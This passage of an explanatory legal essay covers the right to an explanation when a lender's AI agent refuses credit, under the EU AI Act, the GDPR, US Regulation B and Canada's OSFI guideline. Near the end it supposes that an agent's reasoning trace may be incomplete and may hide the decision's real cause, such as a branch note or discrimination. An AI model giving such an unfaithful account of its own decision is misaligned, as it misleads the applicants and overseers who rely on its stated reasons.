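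Articles 13 and 14 concern the loan officer. Under Article 14, people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The experiments on overreliance give little reason to think that an explanation next to the score would achieve this. A log with the officer's name and a timestamp wouldn't prove it either. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to keep evidence of the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

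Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. A human signature therefore wouldn't remove the right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so the woman would rely on the GDPR if the October refusal was fully automated, and on Article 86 if the officer really decided.

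### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR applies in full, but the EU has postponed most of the relevant parts of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems such as those used in lending. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses. The AI Act therefore doesn't yet require a lender to log anything about a credit decision, though financial law may.

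Article 86's start date is less clear. The article is in a chapter that the EU did not postpone, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives August 2, 2026 as the general starting date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment.

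Under another amendment, the Act will cover private companies' high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts the October agent from both Article 86 and the logging rules, at least until the lender significantly redesigns it. For now, the woman's safest claim in the EU would be under the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in the United States

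The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements it, says that the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as the law firm WBK quotes it in *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

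The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to get reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and report the factors where she fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 68:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
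|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size relative to income | 10 | 32 | 28 |
| Past defaults | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 88 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost 22 points on loan size and 15 on past defaults, so loan size comes first. Compared with all applicants, she lost 30 points on defaults and 18 on loan size, so defaults come first. Under the commentary, the lender may use either method. With three factors, the letter would probably mention both loan size and defaults, but with 17, the two methods could select different reasons. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

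The March model has no column of points, so lenders can instead compute feature attributions and report the features that counted most against the applicant. SHAP, one attribution method, also measures each feature from a baseline, so its results depend on the choice of comparison group. If the attributions don't reflect how the model reached its decision, the letter will give the applicant the wrong reasons.

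The commentary also lets lenders name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. "Loan amount relative to income" would be enough, without any mention of $11,000. An American letter can therefore meet the legal standard and still leave the woman unable to predict what would happen if she asked for a smaller loan.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, explained how these rules apply to opaque models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (May 2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular stated that lenders must give precise reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender therefore couldn't lawfully refuse people using a model whose decisions it couldn't explain.

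The CFPB withdrew the circular and dozens of other documents on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the Bureau's head, Russell Vought, as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the Bureau should not rely on the documents during its review.

Withdrawing the circular did not change the Act or Regulation B. Neither has an exception for complicated models, and applicants can still sue under the Act. But the withdrawal removed an official statement that complexity is no defense, and lenders may reasonably expect less pressure from the Bureau.

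### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers the risks that models create for the federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies that OSFI supervises. It does not give borrowers a right to an explanation.

OSFI's guideline doesn't set one level of explainability for every model. Institutions set their own requirements, which may depend on a model's purpose, its autonomy, other regulations and its possible effect on customers. Independent reviewers then evaluate whether the model's workings are explainable enough for its intended use. For "black box approaches", institutions should consider whether they need other controls. OSFI added more guidance on explainability throughout the document after institutions asked for it in a consultation.

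OSFI requires institutions to keep records about their models, not about individual decisions. For each model that carries real risk, an institution must record details including the model's version, data sources, approved uses, known limitations, reviewer and approver. It must also keep a retired model for a set period, as a fallback or for comparison. That could help the woman indirectly, because a lender that still had its March model could rerun her application.

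### Which parts of the file would satisfy the law?

The table applies the EU and US rules to the lender's files, as if both sets of rules covered the loan and the postponed articles were already in force.

| Item | AI Act logging | GDPR explanation | US statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and timestamps | Yes | Too detailed | No |
| Application and credit file | Partly | Shows which data the lender held | Supporting evidence |
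| Officer's approval | Evidence of oversight | Helps show whether a person decided | No |
| March score and cut-off | Partly | Incomplete | Not enough |
| March attributions | Not required | Useful in plain language | Yes, if faithful |
| Result of a rerun with a smaller loan | Not required | Possibly enough with other information | Not required |
| October reasoning trace | Not clearly required | Too long, and possibly incomplete | Only if it matches the real reasons |

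The last row is the hardest to settle. The commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and forbids leaving out a principal one. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". Neither text mentions reasoning traces, but a trace can record exactly what the agent wrote and still fail both standards. For example, a letter based on the trace might leave out the branch employee's note even if the note was a main reason for the October decision.

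The lender could reply that the law has always accepted a loan officer's own account of a refusal. Under the commentary, when a person decides by judgment, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. Officers can also be wrong about what influenced them, so a trace probably deserves similar weight as initial evidence. But unlike an officer, the agent can be run again without the note. A lender that skipped this easy check would have trouble showing that its stated reasons were accurate, and even more trouble if it had only another model's summary of the trace.

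### Causes, or grounds for a challenge?

If an explanation is meant to let people contest a decision, it may not need to describe what caused the decision. The CJEU treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right, and Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly because they could support a challenge without revealing how a model works. Suppose the lender says it refused the woman because of an old default, and she proves that the default belongs to someone else. An officer can then make a new decision on the corrected file. What caused the agent's decision in October no longer matters much, as long as the officer doesn't rely on that decision.

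But if the real cause was the branch note, she would use her one challenge on the wrong issue, and the officer might read the same note and refuse her again. If the cause was her sex or race, she would be even worse off, because a respectable reason in the letter would hide the grounds for a discrimination claim. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski as saying that people with a right against discrimination need to see which factors the decision used.

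BEUC argues that an explanation must let people recognize violations of their rights and decide whether to complain. It wants explanations under Article 86 to cover the specific data used, how they led to the outcome, and failures such as missing human oversight. The lender's record would help reveal missing oversight, since approvals and timestamps can show that an officer spent four seconds on a file. Article 86 requires only an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so BEUC is asking for more than the text clearly provides.

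For most challenges, the woman needs accurate information about which facts made a difference. She doesn't need to know how the agent's network turned them into a refusal. For a discrimination claim, she may also need the lender's approval rates for men and women.
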